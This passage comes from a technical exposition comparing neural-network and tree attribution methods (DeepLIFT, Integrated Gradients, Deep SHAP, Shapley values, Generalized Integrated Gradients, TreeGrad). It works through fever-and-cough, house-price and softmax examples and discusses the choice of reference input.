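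A test on handwritten digits involved turning one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3, by erasing up to 157 of the 784 pixels. RevealCancel chose the most effective pixels, and replacing it with Rescale in some layers made the results worse. Integrated Gradients did about as well with 5 steps as with 10, and about as well as gradient times input, so Shrikumar and colleagues infer that saturation is uncommon in this dataset. The two experiments therefore don't support a single rule for every layer, and a user who picks the rule layer by layer has to justify that choice too.

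### Two networks that compute the same function

The strongest theoretical objection to DeepLIFT is that its attributions can depend on how someone writes the network. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives a pair of networks that shows this. To make the example concrete, let $x_1$ be a patient's temperature in degrees above normal and $x_2$ the number of doses of a medicine. The first degree is harmless, each further degree adds a point to a risk score, and each dose removes one. The score can't fall below zero. These two networks both calculate it:

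$$A = \text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr),$$

$$B = \text{ReLU}\bigl(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\bigr).$$

The two networks differ only in where they subtract the harmless degree. A patient with three extra degrees and one dose scores 1 in both, and the reference, $(0,0)$, scores 0.

In network A, the outer ReLU's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its multiplier is 1/2. This halves both contributions, giving temperature 1.5 and medicine −0.5. In network B, the inner ReLU for temperature outputs 2 for a change of 3 degrees, so its multiplier is 2/3. The outer ReLU's multiplier is 1, so temperature gets 2 and medicine −1.

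| Network | Integrated Gradients | DeepLIFT with Rescale | DeepLIFT with RevealCancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| B | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 | 1.5 and −0.5 |

The paper attributes this to the chain rule failing for finite differences. But its formula covers a chain with one intermediate value, where the rule holds because the intermediate differences cancel. The problem arises when a unit combines several inputs, because there is no unique way to divide the finite change in its output among them. The network's layout then determines which features share the effect of a threshold.

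RevealCancel gives the same result for both networks here, but it isn't invariant in general. For $\text{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ at $(1,1)$, with reference $(0,0)$, RevealCancel attributes 2/3 to $x_1$ and 1/3 to $x_2$. If the network instead computes $2x_2$ and $x_2$ in separate units and subtracts the second from the first, the function is unchanged, but the attributions become 3/4 and 1/4.

This is the same kind of fault as branch averaging's dependence on the order of a tree's splits. Its practical importance is harder to judge, since two separately trained networks rarely compute exactly the same function. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* argues that a network with more parameters than it needs can represent the same function in several ways, and that training may end at any of them. The fault matters more to a user who compares explanations across retrained models than to one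 who examines a single fixed network.

In theory, Integrated Gradients is invariant to how a network is written, because gradients depend only on the function the network computes. Software can break this invariance when the whole line from the reference to the input runs along a corner of the function. Suppose a network calculates $80\max(x_1, x_2)$, with the usual patient and reference. One can write the maximum as $x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ or as $x_1 + \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. The two symptoms are equal at every point of the line, so the ReLU's input is always 0, where software typically sets its slope to 0. The first version therefore assigns all 80 points to cough, and the second assigns them all to fever.

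Softplus, a smooth approximation to ReLU, has a slope of 1/2 there, so both versions would give 40 and 40. Using softplus is a natural fix because Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that Integrated Gradients gives the same result for ReLU networks as for their softplus approximations. Trained weights will rarely line up so exactly, so this gap matters much less than DeepLIFT's.

### What DeepLIFT's users gain

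DeepLIFT's main advantage is speed. For one reference input, it needs a single backward pass, while Integrated Gradients with 50 steps needs 50. DeepLIFT also requires a run on the reference input, but the user can store the results and reuse them for every prediction. In *Interpretable Neural Networks*, Tseng also counts exactness as an advantage. DeepLIFT doesn't approximate an integral, so its attributions add up without any tuning of step sizes. However, they are exact only under DeepLIFT's own rules, which can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function, as networks A and B show.

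Integrated Gradients is easier to program than DeepLIFT because it calls the ordinary gradient function in a loop. Tseng mentions a seven-line implementation. DeepLIFT has to change how the software propagates signals backwards, which he describes as tricky. Ancona and colleagues reduced this difficulty for two of the gradient-based methods they compared by rewriting them in a common form that is easier to implement.

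DeepLIFT also needs a rule for every operation in the network. Its Rescale rule only applies to functions with one input, so it doesn't cover attention, which multiplies signals together. Shrikumar and colleagues left open how to handle recurrent networks and units that take the maximum of several inputs. Integrated Gradients works with any of these as long as the software can differentiate them.

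### Deep SHAP

Lundberg and Lee's Deep SHAP keeps DeepLIFT's backward pass but gets each multiplier from a Shapley value. For each small component of the network, it computes the exact SHAP value of each input and divides it by that input's difference from its reference value. It then combines the components' multipliers using the chain rule. Exact SHAP values are quick to compute for linear layers, activation functions with one input, and maximum units.

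Gradient-based attribution and Shapley values differ most clearly for units that output the maximum of their inputs. Lundberg and Lee told 52 people a story in which three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together won \$5, one dollar for each correct answer by the best player. The gradient of the maximum is 1 for the first man and 0 for the others, so a method based on it gives him the full \$5. The Shapley values are \$3, \$2 and \$0, because the first two men split the \$4 that either could have won alone, and the first also gets the dollar that only he could add. People's own divisions of the money matched SHAP much more closely than DeepLIFT. Like the fever-and-cough survey, this is weak evidence about explanations of large models.

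The original Deep SHAP used the average input as its reference. This gives the right answer for a linear model, but a nonlinear model's output for the average input generally differs from its average output. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, the average patient has half a fever and half a cough. The network that needs both symptoms scores this patient 0, while the average score is 20. With the average patient as its reference, Deep SHAP gives each symptom 40 instead of the correct SHAP value of 30. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) calls a single average reference the wrong approach for nonlinear models.

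The remedy is to use real background patients one at a time and average the results, which *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) justifies by showing that SHAP values are themselves such averages. For the patient with both symptoms:

| Background patient | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither symptom | 40 | 40 |
| Fever only | 0 | 80 |
| Cough only | 80 | 0 |
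| Both symptoms | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 30 | 30 |

These rows match the comparisons Tree SHAP makes for the fever-and-cough tree when it uses background data. Averaging reduces DeepLIFT's speed advantage, since 100 background patients require 100 backward passes. In genomics, the references are often randomly shuffled copies of the DNA sequence being explained, and tangermeme's *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP* averages attributions over such copies.

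The match with Tree SHAP does not hold for every network. With a single fixed reference, Deep SHAP can be inexact even for one ReLU, although Sarpong and Commey write that it is exact for linear layers combined with ReLUs. For $\text{ReLU}(2x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ with reference $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, neither feature raises the output above 0 by itself, but together they raise it to 1, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. Deep SHAP replaces the ReLU with a slope of 1/3 and gives 2/3 to $x_1$ and 1/3 to $x_2$.

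Each component's solution is correct here, but joining them introduces an error, because the chain rule replaces the ReLU with a straight line and so leaves out what happens when only some of the features are present. Deep SHAP is exact if the whole network is linear, or if each nonlinear part depends on only one feature and the network adds up the results. It can also be exact by symmetry, as in the fever example. Otherwise it is an approximation, and the completeness check can't detect the error, since 2/3 and 1/3 also add up to 1. The SHAP package's documentation describes its deep-network explainer as "meant to approximate SHAP values".

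The same backward pass can run through a chain of different kinds of model. For example, if a bank feeds a neural network's output into boosted trees, Deep SHAP can divide credit for the trees' prediction among their inputs, then pass it back through the network to the original features. In the published version of the 2021 paper, Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022) report that their generalized method was about ten times as fast as methods that treat the model as a black box, and that its explanations were equally good on biological, health and financial data. The method also works when separate institutions own the models in the chain.

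## How Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are related

For the patient with fever and cough, Integrated Gradients gives each symptom 40 points, and so does the Shapley formula with a symptom-free patient as the reference input. The Shapley method averages differences between predictions over the orders in which features are added, while Integrated Gradients averages slopes along a line. Both methods apply the same formula, but to different functions.

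### The Shapley value as an integral

Suppose each feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. All orders of arrival are then equally likely, so a feature's Shapley value is its average effect on $v$ when it arrives. If it arrives at time $t$, each of the other features has already arrived with probability $t$.

To turn this into a formula, let $F$ be the expected value of $v$ when the model knows feature $j$ with probability $t_j$, independently of the others:

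$$F(t_1,\dots,t_d)=\sum_{S\subseteq D}\Bigl(\prod_{j\in S}t_j\Bigr)\Bigl(\prod_{j\notin S}(1-t_j)\Bigr)\,v(S).$$

Guillermo Owen introduced this function in 1972 and called it the multilinear extension of $v$. It is linear in each probability when the others are fixed. Its derivative with respect to $t_i$ is therefore the expected $v$ with feature $i$ known, minus the expected $v$ with it unknown. Averaging over the arrival times gives

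$$\phi_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial t_i}(t,\dots,t)\,dt.$$

This is called the diagonal formula because all the probabilities rise together from 0 to 1. It agrees with the usual definition because, when feature $i$ arrives at time $t$, the features already present are exactly those in $S$ with probability $t^{|S|}(1-t)^{d-|S|-1}$. Integrating this over $t$ from 0 to 1 gives the Shapley weight, $|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!/d!$.

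With the symptom-free reference, $v$ is 80 when both symptoms are known and 0 otherwise, so $F = 80\,t_1t_2$. The derivative for fever is $80\,t_2$. On the diagonal, where $t_1 = t_2 = t$, this equals $80t$, and its integral from 0 to 1 is 40.

Integrated Gradients has the same form. Let $G$ be the network's output when feature $j$ has moved a fraction $t_j$ of the way from its reference value to its actual value:

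$$G(t_1,\dots,t_d)=f\bigl(r_1+t_1(x_1-r_1),\ \dots,\ r_d+t_d(x_d-r_d)\bigr).$$

The derivative of $G$ with respect to $t_i$ is $(x_i-r_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$, so the attribution is

$$\text{IG}_i=\int_0^1\frac{\partial G}{\partial t_i}(t,\dots,t)\,dt.$$

$F$ and $G$ are equal at the corners of the cube, where every $t_j$ is 0 or 1, because both give the prediction for an input that takes some features from $x$ and the rest from $r$. They can differ everywhere else. When both fractions are 1/2, $F$ is 20, the average score of four patients, one of whom has both symptoms. $G$ is 0, the network's score for one patient with half a fever and half a cough. Shapley values depend only on the predictions at the corners, whereas Integrated Gradients depends on the predictions for inputs between them.

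### When they agree

$F$ is the only function that matches the corner values and is linear in each $t_j$ separately. If the network is linear in each feature when the others are fixed, then $G$ equals $F$, and the two methods give the same attributions. This condition allows products of different features but not squares.

For example, suppose a house's price is its floor area times the local price per square metre. The reference house has 90 square metres at 2,500 euros each, and the house being explained has 100 at 3,000, so it costs 75,000 euros more. The extra ten square metres add 25,000 euros at the reference rate and 30,000 at the higher rate. The Shapley value of the area is the average of the two, 27,500 euros. Along the straight line from the reference house to the other, the rate averages 2,750 euros, so Integrated Gradients also gives the area $10 \times 2{,}750 = 27{,}500$ euros.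 Both methods attribute the remaining 47,500 euros to the rate.

The two methods still agree if we add a separate function of each feature, even a curved one, since both credit each feature with the change in its own function. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves that the methods agree in general only when the function is a multilinear function plus a sum of functions of single features. For other functions, they can still agree for a particular input and reference, as they do for the fever-and-cough network, whose symmetry forces both methods to split the credit equally.

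Geometrically, each order of arrival corresponds to a path from $r$ to $x$ along the edges of the cube, with one feature changing at a time. The Shapley value averages over all $d!$ such paths, while Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (Ward, Kamkar and Budzik, 2020) shows that for a product of two features, switching from the diagonal to another path shifts the attributions in proportion to the area between the paths. The two edge paths enclose equal areas on opposite sides of the diagonal, so averaging their attributions gives the same result as the diagonal. The theorem covers products of pairs, but the argument from $F$ and $G$ also works for longer products.

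Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that a single edge path satisfies completeness, zero credit for missing features and consistency. Always adding the features in the same order therefore gives attributions that meet all three conditions but aren't Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee claimed that these conditions single out the Shapley value, as described in the first section, but symmetry has to be a separate condition.

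Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can agree with each other but not with Deep SHAP. For the product $x_1x_2x_3$, with baseline $(0,0,0)$ and input $(1,1,1)$, both give 1/3 to each feature. If the network multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ first and then by $x_3$, Deep SHAP gives 1/4 each to $x_1$ and $x_2$, and 1/2 to $x_3$.

### A case where they differ

The previous section used the network

$$f(x_1,x_2)=\text{ReLU}(2x_1+x_2-2)$$

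to show an error in Deep SHAP. With reference $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$, the output is 0 at three corners and 1 at the fourth, so $F=t_1t_2$. The diagonal formula gives each feature $\int_0^1 t\,dt = 1/2$.

Along the straight line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the sum inside the ReLU is $3t-2$, which is positive only when $t$ is above 2/3. Over that last third of the line, the slope is 2 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$, so Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ an attribution of $2 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac23$ and $x_2$ an attribution of $\tfrac13$. These are the exact Integrated Gradients attributions, whereas Deep SHAP produces the same numbers as an approximation of the Shapley values.

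The Shapley value assigns credit by switching each feature from its reference value to its actual value in one step. Neither switch activates the ReLU by itself, so the features share the credit equally. Integrated Gradients measures how much each feature adds to the output while all of them increase together. Once the ReLU is active, $x_1$ raises the output twice as fast as $x_2$, so it gets twice the credit.

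Sundararajan and Najmi connect the two methods by splitting each feature's change into $m$ small steps and treating every step as a separate player. A feature's attribution is the sum of the Shapley values of its steps. With $m=1$, this is the ordinary Shapley value. As $m$ grows, nearly all random orders of the steps stay close to the diagonal, the straight path from the baseline to the input that Integrated Gradients uses. For a smooth function, the attributions therefore approach those of Integrated Gradients. In the example, $x_1$ gets 0.5 with one step, 0.67 with two, 0.65 with three, and 2/3 in the limit.

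Whether intermediate steps make sense depends on the features. Ward and colleagues compare these steps to adding half a player to a sports team. A one-step comparison is natural for a yes-or-no feature, but age, blood pressure and brightness take intermediate values. If a table has both kinds of feature, neither approach fits every column.

### What each theory guarantees

Economists had already developed both methods for sharing the cost of a joint service among users who demand different amounts of it. Shapley values correspond to the discrete method, called Shapley-Shubik, and Integrated Gradients to the continuous one, called Aumann-Shapley. Sundararajan and Najmi show how to turn any attribution problem into two cost-sharing problems, so uniqueness theorems from economics also apply to attribution. Neither method's attributions change when temperature is converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit.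 Both also satisfy the axioms listed for Integrated Gradients in the previous section, but one further axiom distinguishes them.

Integrated Gradients is the only method that also satisfies proportionality. This property requires attributions to be proportional to the feature values when the reference is zero and the model depends only on the sum of the features. For $(x_1+x_2)^3$ at $(5,1)$, Integrated Gradients divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, the same five-to-one ratio as the features, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are amounts of the same drug from two bottles, it would be odd to credit a milligram from one bottle more than a milligram from the other, as the Shapley value does.

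The Shapley value instead adds demand monotonicity. If the output never falls when a feature rises, then raising that feature must not lower its attribution. Integrated Gradients can fail this badly. In the bicycle workshop from the previous section, suppose there are two frames and three pairs of wheels, and compare with an empty workshop. It can build two bicycles, and Integrated Gradients credits both to the frames because they are scarcer. If the manager buys two more frames, the workshop can build three bicycles, but now the wheels are scarcer and the frames' attribution falls from 2 to 0. Their Shapley value rises from 1 to 1.5. (Sundararajan and Najmi print values of 2.5 and −1.5 for this function at $(5,1)$, but their own formula gives 1/2 and 1/2.)

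Preprocessing also affects the two methods differently. Analysts often give a network the logarithm of income or the square of a length. Ward and colleagues note that such a transformation does not change Shapley values, because each corner still represents the same person or object, but it bends the path that Integrated Gradients follows.

Replacing an input with an invertible nonlinear function of it can change the Integrated Gradients attributions but not the Shapley values. Suppose a network calculates the volume of a box with a square base as $h\,w^2$, where $h$ is the height and $w$ is the width, and we explain its output at $h = w = 1$ against a baseline of $h = w = 0$. Integrated Gradients gives 1/3 to height and 2/3 to width. If the network instead receives the area of the base, $a = w^2$, and calculates $h\,a$, each input gets 1/2. The Shapley values are 1/2 in both versions. One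 can defend 2/3 because the width counts in two dimensions, but a bank probably wouldn't want its reasons for refusing a loan to depend on whether its engineers log-transformed an input.

### How much the difference matters in fitted networks

Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022) compared the methods on simulated tabular data in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*. In each of two experiments, they drew 10,000 samples with independent features uniformly distributed between −1 and 2, calculated the outcome from a known function, and added noise with a variance of 0.25. They trained a ReLU network on this data and explained its predictions for 100 random inputs, using a reference input with every feature at 0.5, the middle of its range.

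The first function was a sum of five curves, one per feature, including a cube and an exponential. The two methods agree exactly on such a function, so any difference must come from the network's error in approximating it. The differences were about the same size for three features and smaller for the other two. Feng and colleagues judge none of them substantial.

The second function contained interactions:

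$$x_1+\dots+x_8+x_1x_2+0.5\,x_3x_4^2+2\max(x_5,x_6)+1.5\,|x_7+x_8|.$$

Here the methods give different attributions even on the true function, except for $x_1$ and $x_2$. Fitting a network did not make the differences substantially larger. The paper concludes that the differences are "not excessively big" and recommends Shapley values because they also work for trees.

The paper presents the differences as histograms but doesn't compare them with the size of the attributions, so this conclusion is hard to judge. One can calculate both quantities for the true function. The averages below are over all inputs in the simulated range.

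| Feature | Average difference between the methods | Average size of the Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$, in a product | 0 | 1.13 |
| $x_3$, multiplied by a square | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| $x_5$, in a maximum | 0.25 | 1.50 |

The difference is about 5% for $x_3$ and 17% for $x_5$, but it can be much larger for individual inputs. If $x_5$ is 2 and $x_6$ is 1.99, Integrated Gradients gives $x_5$ all 3 points from the maximum, while the Shapley values are about 1.5 each. The choice of method probably matters little for a rough ranking of features across many predictions, but it could change the main reason given to a customer who receives a single explanation.

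These simulations also leave out correlated features, and correlation affects how realistic the inputs on each path are. Suppose a four-year-old weighs 17 kilograms and the reference person is 40 years old and weighs 90. One corner is a four-year-old who weighs 90 kilograms, but the midpoint of the line is a 22-year-old who weighs 53.5, which is plausible.

### Extending the straight line to trees

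Generalized Integrated Gradients, from Merrill and colleagues, keeps the straight line but also counts the jumps that ordinary Integrated Gradients misses in trees:

1. Find every point at which the line from $r$ to $x$ crosses a threshold of a tree.
2. Between those points, integrate the gradient as usual. For a model made only of trees, this part is zero.
3. Where the line crosses the threshold of one feature, give that feature the whole jump.
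4. Where it crosses the thresholds of several features at once, divide the jump by the Shapley formula, using the model's outputs in the regions that meet at that point.

The third step comes from replacing the jump with steeper and steeper ramps and taking the limit of their attributions. On each ramp, only the feature with the threshold changes the output, so it gets all the credit.

A lender may convert the score from boosted trees into a rank among all applicants, or use a neural network to combine the scores of several models. The method can explain the final output of such a system if every jump in that output occurs at a threshold of a single feature or where such thresholds meet.

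Merrill and colleagues prove that their method is the only one that satisfies their axioms. But one of these axioms requires that changes to the model away from the path leave the attributions unchanged. This excludes Shapley values, which depend on corners far from the path. The theorem therefore doesn't show which of the two methods is better for trees.

The method can also be very sensitive to thresholds. Suppose a tree outputs 80 if a patient's temperature is above 38 °C and cough severity is above 5 on a ten-point scale, and 0 otherwise. The patient has a temperature of 39 °C and a severity of 10, and the reference patient has 37 °C and no cough. The line between them crosses both thresholds at its midpoint, so each feature gets 40. If the severity threshold is 6 instead, the line crosses the temperature threshold first, where the score doesn't change, and then the severity threshold,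 where the score jumps to 80. Cough therefore gets 80 and temperature gets 0. With a severity threshold of 4, temperature gets 80 and cough gets 0.

| Threshold for cough severity | Generalized Integrated Gradients: temperature, cough | Shapley value: temperature, cough |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80, 0 | 40, 40 |
| 5 | 40, 40 | 40, 40 |
| 6 | 0, 80 | 40, 40 |

All three trees make the same predictions for these two patients and for both mixtures of their features. With many trees and many reference patients, the thresholds fall at different points along the lines, so the extremes partly average out.

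Ward and colleagues argue that the method recovers Shapley values for yes-or-no features because it uses the Shapley formula at the jumps. This requires the line to cross all the thresholds together, as it does if every tree puts them halfway between 0 and 1. Because the method "just uses BShap" (the Shapley value with a single reference) at the jumps, Feng and colleagues don't consider it particularly novel.

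The method's original tests were modest. In one, XGBoost models learned to classify points in two moon-shaped groups, with one extra feature. That feature received no credit when it was pure noise, some when it mixed noise with the correct label, and all of it when it was the label itself. Most reasonable attribution methods would pass this test. In another, the points came from two overlapping ovals. The method's attributions fell into clearer groups than those from Tree SHAP, with one group for each oval and one for the overlap. This shows that the attributions follow the structure of the data, but their accuracy couldn't be checked because the correct credit for each coordinate was unknown.

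Ward and colleagues, who worked at the same company, later designed an experiment to distinguish the two methods. They generated 600 points in two clusters along a diagonal, so that the two features were strongly correlated, and trained an ensemble of randomized trees to tell two classes apart. They then explained the ensemble's predictions for 20 points on the diagonal, using the 600 points as references. Both methods gave the two features nearly equal credit.

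They then retrained the model with some points spread evenly over the whole square. From these points, the model could learn the asymmetric arrangement of the true classes away from the diagonal. With 100 extra points, the Shapley value of the first feature was up to twice that of the second, or slightly more. With 200, it was up to six times as large. The Generalized Integrated Gradients attributions changed much less.

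Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that Shapley values are sensitive to regions where the model has seen little data. This is a concern with the first models, where the equal split depended on the trees' predictions in an almost empty region. But the extra points made the model more accurate, and the Shapley values changed because the model had learned something about the first feature. An explanation that hardly changes is reassuring to someone who cares only about typical inputs, but it would be a drawback for someone who wants to know how the model treats unusual ones.

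### Gradients with respect to knowing a feature

TreeGrad, from Li and colleagues, differentiates $F$, which has no jumps because it is a polynomial in the probabilities.

| Method | Function it differentiates | What changes along the path |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | The network's output | Feature values |
| Generalized Integrated Gradients | The model's output, with jumps added separately | Feature values |
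| TreeGrad-Shap | The expected $v$ | The probability that each feature is known |

TreeGrad-Shap evaluates the diagonal formula with Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a standard rule for numerical integration. For a tree of depth $D$, the derivative of $F$ along the diagonal is a polynomial of degree at most $D-1$, which the rule integrates exactly from about $D/2$ well-chosen points. In the two-symptom example, the derivative is $80t$, and evaluating it only at $t = 1/2$ gives the exact answer of 40. Integrated Gradients usually needs many more points because a network's slope along the line isn't a polynomial of known degree.

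For a deeper tree, using only the gradient at $t=1/2$ gives the Banzhaf value, another measure from game theory. It averages a feature's effect over all subsets of the other features with equal weight, and its values don't generally add up to the prediction.

Li and colleagues also use the gradients to rank features. They look for a set of features such that the prediction is high when only those features are known and low when only the others are known. Their method, TreeGrad-Ranker, starts with every feature known with probability 1/2, repeatedly moves the probabilities in the direction that improves this objective, and scores each feature by its average gradient over the steps. These scores aren't linear, so adding up a feature's scores from separate trees doesn't give its score for the whole model. The scores of all the features also need not sum to the prediction, so TreeGrad-Ranker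 is suited to choosing features, and the Shapley version should be used to divide a prediction among them.

### Hidden units and the choice of axes

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks use attributions to measure how strongly a unit in one layer affects a unit in a later one. The features are then the values of hidden units. The earlier layer can have many equivalent descriptions, because rotating its coordinate axes and adjusting the next layer's weights to compensate doesn't change what the network computes.

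Rotation changes the cube's corners but not the straight line between two points. For $x_1x_2x_3$, both methods gave each unit 1/3. Keep the axis for $x_1$ and replace the other two with

$$p=\frac{x_2+x_3}{\sqrt2},\qquad q=\frac{x_2-x_3}{\sqrt2}.$$

In the new variables, the function is $x_1(p^2-q^2)/2$. Only $x_1$ and $p$ differ between the reference and the input, and neither raises the output without the other, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. The Shapley value of $x_1$ therefore rises from 1/3 to 1/2, although neither $x_1$ nor the function's output has changed. Integrated Gradients still gives 1/3 to $x_1$, and gives $p$ the 2/3 that $x_2$ and $x_3$ had together.

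This leads to an argument that Integrated Gradients is the only suitable path method for hidden layers. It starts from a theorem that any method with a few standard properties, including completeness and linearity, is a weighted average over paths from the reference to the input on which no coordinate reverses direction. The argument adds the requirement that if one axis points straight from the reference to the input, that axis should get all the credit, since nothing changes along the others.

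The proof uses a function shaped like a narrow ridge. Its height rises steadily along the straight line from $r$ to $x$ and drops off sharply on both sides. A path that leaves the line goes down from the ridge at a low point and climbs back at a higher one. The climb is larger than the descent, so the sideways directions end up with positive credit. Every path except the straight line produces this positive credit, and positive amounts can't cancel, so all the weight must be on the straight line.

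The argument depends on using the same paths whichever way the axes point. Shapley values recalculated with the new axes also pass the test, because a coordinate that doesn't change gets zero. They fail only because the edge paths change with the axes, which is why the value for $x_1$ changed in the example. How much that matters depends on whether the axes mean anything. Age and income are natural axes, and the units of a ReLU layer are too, to some extent, because the nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. The argument is more convincing for layers where no nonlinearity picks out particular directions.

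Shapley values are invariant to any one-to-one rescaling of a single feature, even a nonlinear one, but not to rotations that mix features, whereas Integrated Gradients is invariant to rotations but not to nonlinear rescalings.

Critics of Integrated Gradients object to its assumptions more than to the proof. One objection is that the slope near the reference shouldn't count. For instance, if the reference sets every unit in a layer to zero, the network may never be in that state, yet the method weights the slope there as heavily as the slope at the actual input. Another objection is that completeness isn't worth having, because when features interact, there may be no sensible way to divide the output into parts that add up. This objection also applies to Shapley values.

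Defenders of completeness reply that without it, nothing fixes the scale of the attributions, so it is unclear in what sense they are shares of the output. This is a reasonable argument for a report to a customer, which has to account for the whole score. The argument is weaker when the aim is to find units worth studying, because attributions used only for ranking don't need to sum to the output.

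### Gradients compared with ablation

Ablation is the equivalent of leave-one-out for hidden components. It measures a component's effect by setting it to a reference value and running the network again. Multiplying each component's gradient by its distance from the reference value estimates these effects with less computation, because a single gradient calculation covers all the components.

Researchers who trace computations in language models report that gradient estimates, especially from Integrated Gradients, are often almost identical to ablation results. In Mamba, a language model without attention, maps of the two quantities for each component look nearly the same. Much of this experience comes from simple tasks, and the match isn't guaranteed. The known exception occurs when a softmax, which turns scores into weights that sum to 1, is saturated.

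Suppose an attention unit divides its weight between two words, and the first word's score is higher by $s$. The first word's weight is then $1/(1+e^{-s})$. Ablation sets $s$ to 0, which lowers that weight to 0.5.

| Score difference $s$ | Weight of the first word | Drop under ablation | Gradient estimate of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.231 | 0.197 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.453 | 0.136 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.49995 | 0.00045 |

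The estimate is 15% too low when the unit's output is uncertain and too low by a factor of about 1,100 when it is nearly certain. This is a serious problem because a network's most certain decisions may be among the most important things it has learned. Integrated Gradients gives the exact drop in each row because only one quantity changes.

Ablating one unit at a time also misses redundant units, as leave-one-out missed the two redundant symptoms, but Integrated Gradients credits them. A close match between the methods therefore suggests that there is little redundancy among that network's components on that task.

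Ablating combinations of units avoids this blind spot, and Shapley values can be calculated this way. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) calculate them for each unit, separately for every part of the output, such as each pixel of a generated image. They applied the method to networks as large as Mixtral-8x7B, a language model with 56 billion parameters, and found that some of its expert subnetworks specialize in particular languages.

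## Choosing a reference input, or training a network to do without one

Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT divide the difference between a network's output for the actual input and its output for a reference input. The reference therefore determines how many points there are to divide as well as which features get them. Suppose a network scores patients with the product

$$f(x_1,x_2)=80\,x_1x_2,$$

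where $x_1$ is fever and $x_2$ is cough, and the patient has both symptoms, so the score is 80. With a symptom-free reference, $(0,0)$, Integrated Gradients gives each symptom 40. With the reference $(0.5,0.5)$, the network already outputs 20 at the reference, so only 60 points remain and each symptom gets 30. These are also the SHAP values of the fever-and-cough tree when the four combinations of symptoms are equally common. With a reference patient who has a fever but no cough, cough gets 80 and fever gets 0.

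All three calculations are correct, but they compare the patient with different people.

### What the common references leave out

A feature that equals its reference value gets no credit, so with a black reference image, black pixels get none, however much the network relies on them. *Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (Choi, Duplessis and Belongie, 2025) shows photographs with altered brightness or saturation where the attributions leave out the dark hull of a boat and the top of a boot for this reason. A white reference would have the same problem with white pixels.

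Using a blurred copy of the photograph as the reference avoids favouring one colour. Blurring removes edges and fine texture but keeps large areas of colour, so a smooth region such as a clear sky hardly changes and gets little credit. If the photograph is already blurry, there is almost nothing to attribute. A blurred reference also may not lower the prediction. Choi and colleagues point out that networks trained on blurred or slightly noisy copies of images can be at least as confident about such copies as about the originals. With a reference of random noise, neighbouring pixels of the same object can get very different scores.

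Sarpong and Commey mention a paraphrase as a reference for a sentence. For tables, analysts often rescale each column to have a mean of 0, which makes a reference of all zeros the average input.

### Why the average input is not a neutral reference

In *Interpretable Neural Networks*, Tseng argues that the model's prediction for the reference should equal its prior. If 2% of the photos in a dataset show meerkats, the network should give the reference a 2% chance of showing one. The attributions for a new photo should then measure how far the photo moved the prediction from 2%. To get such a reference, Tseng suggests averaging all the images in the dataset.

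The aim is sensible, but the average image doesn't achieve it because its prediction generally differs from the average prediction. The average input was the wrong reference for Deep SHAP for the same reason. Curvature is one cause, as in the earlier drug example, where the average dose of 10 has a predicted benefit of 10 but the average predicted benefit is 5. A dose of 8, with a predicted benefit of 8, therefore contributes −2 relative to the average dose but +3 relative to the average prediction.

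Correlation between features has a similar effect, even in a model that is linear in each feature separately. In the correlated population from earlier, where 40% of patients have both symptoms, the product network gives the average patient, $(0.5, 0.5)$, a score of 20, but its average score across all patients is 32. The gap of 12 is 80 times the covariance of fever and cough, which is $0.4 - 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.15$.

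The average of many photographs is a blur unlike any of them, and nothing in training makes the network give it a 2% chance of being a meerkat. Training does, however, push the average prediction towards 2%. The last layer of a classifier normally adds an adjustable constant to each class score. For cross-entropy, the usual training loss, the derivative with respect to the meerkat constant is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl(p(x_k)-y_k\bigr),$$

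where $p(x_k)$ is the predicted probability that photo $k$ shows a meerkat, and $y_k$ is 1 if it does and 0 if not. At the minimum of the loss this derivative is zero, so the average predicted probability equals the share of meerkats. Tseng's argument therefore supports averaging the predictions over the data, not averaging the inputs.

This only works for probabilities. Suppose the network gives every meerkat photo a probability of 0.99 and every other photo 0.0001. The average probability is about 2%, or log odds of −3.9, but the average of the log odds is −8.9, or a probability of about 0.013%. So someone who explains log odds, perhaps to avoid saturation, starts from a value that isn't the network's prior belief in Tseng's sense.

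### Expected gradients

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, replace the single reference with the whole dataset. Their method, expected gradients, averages Integrated Gradients over references $x'$ drawn from the data $D$:

$$\text{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\ \alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x_i')\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

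In practice, a computer estimates this average by sampling:

1. Draw a reference from the training data and a fraction $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
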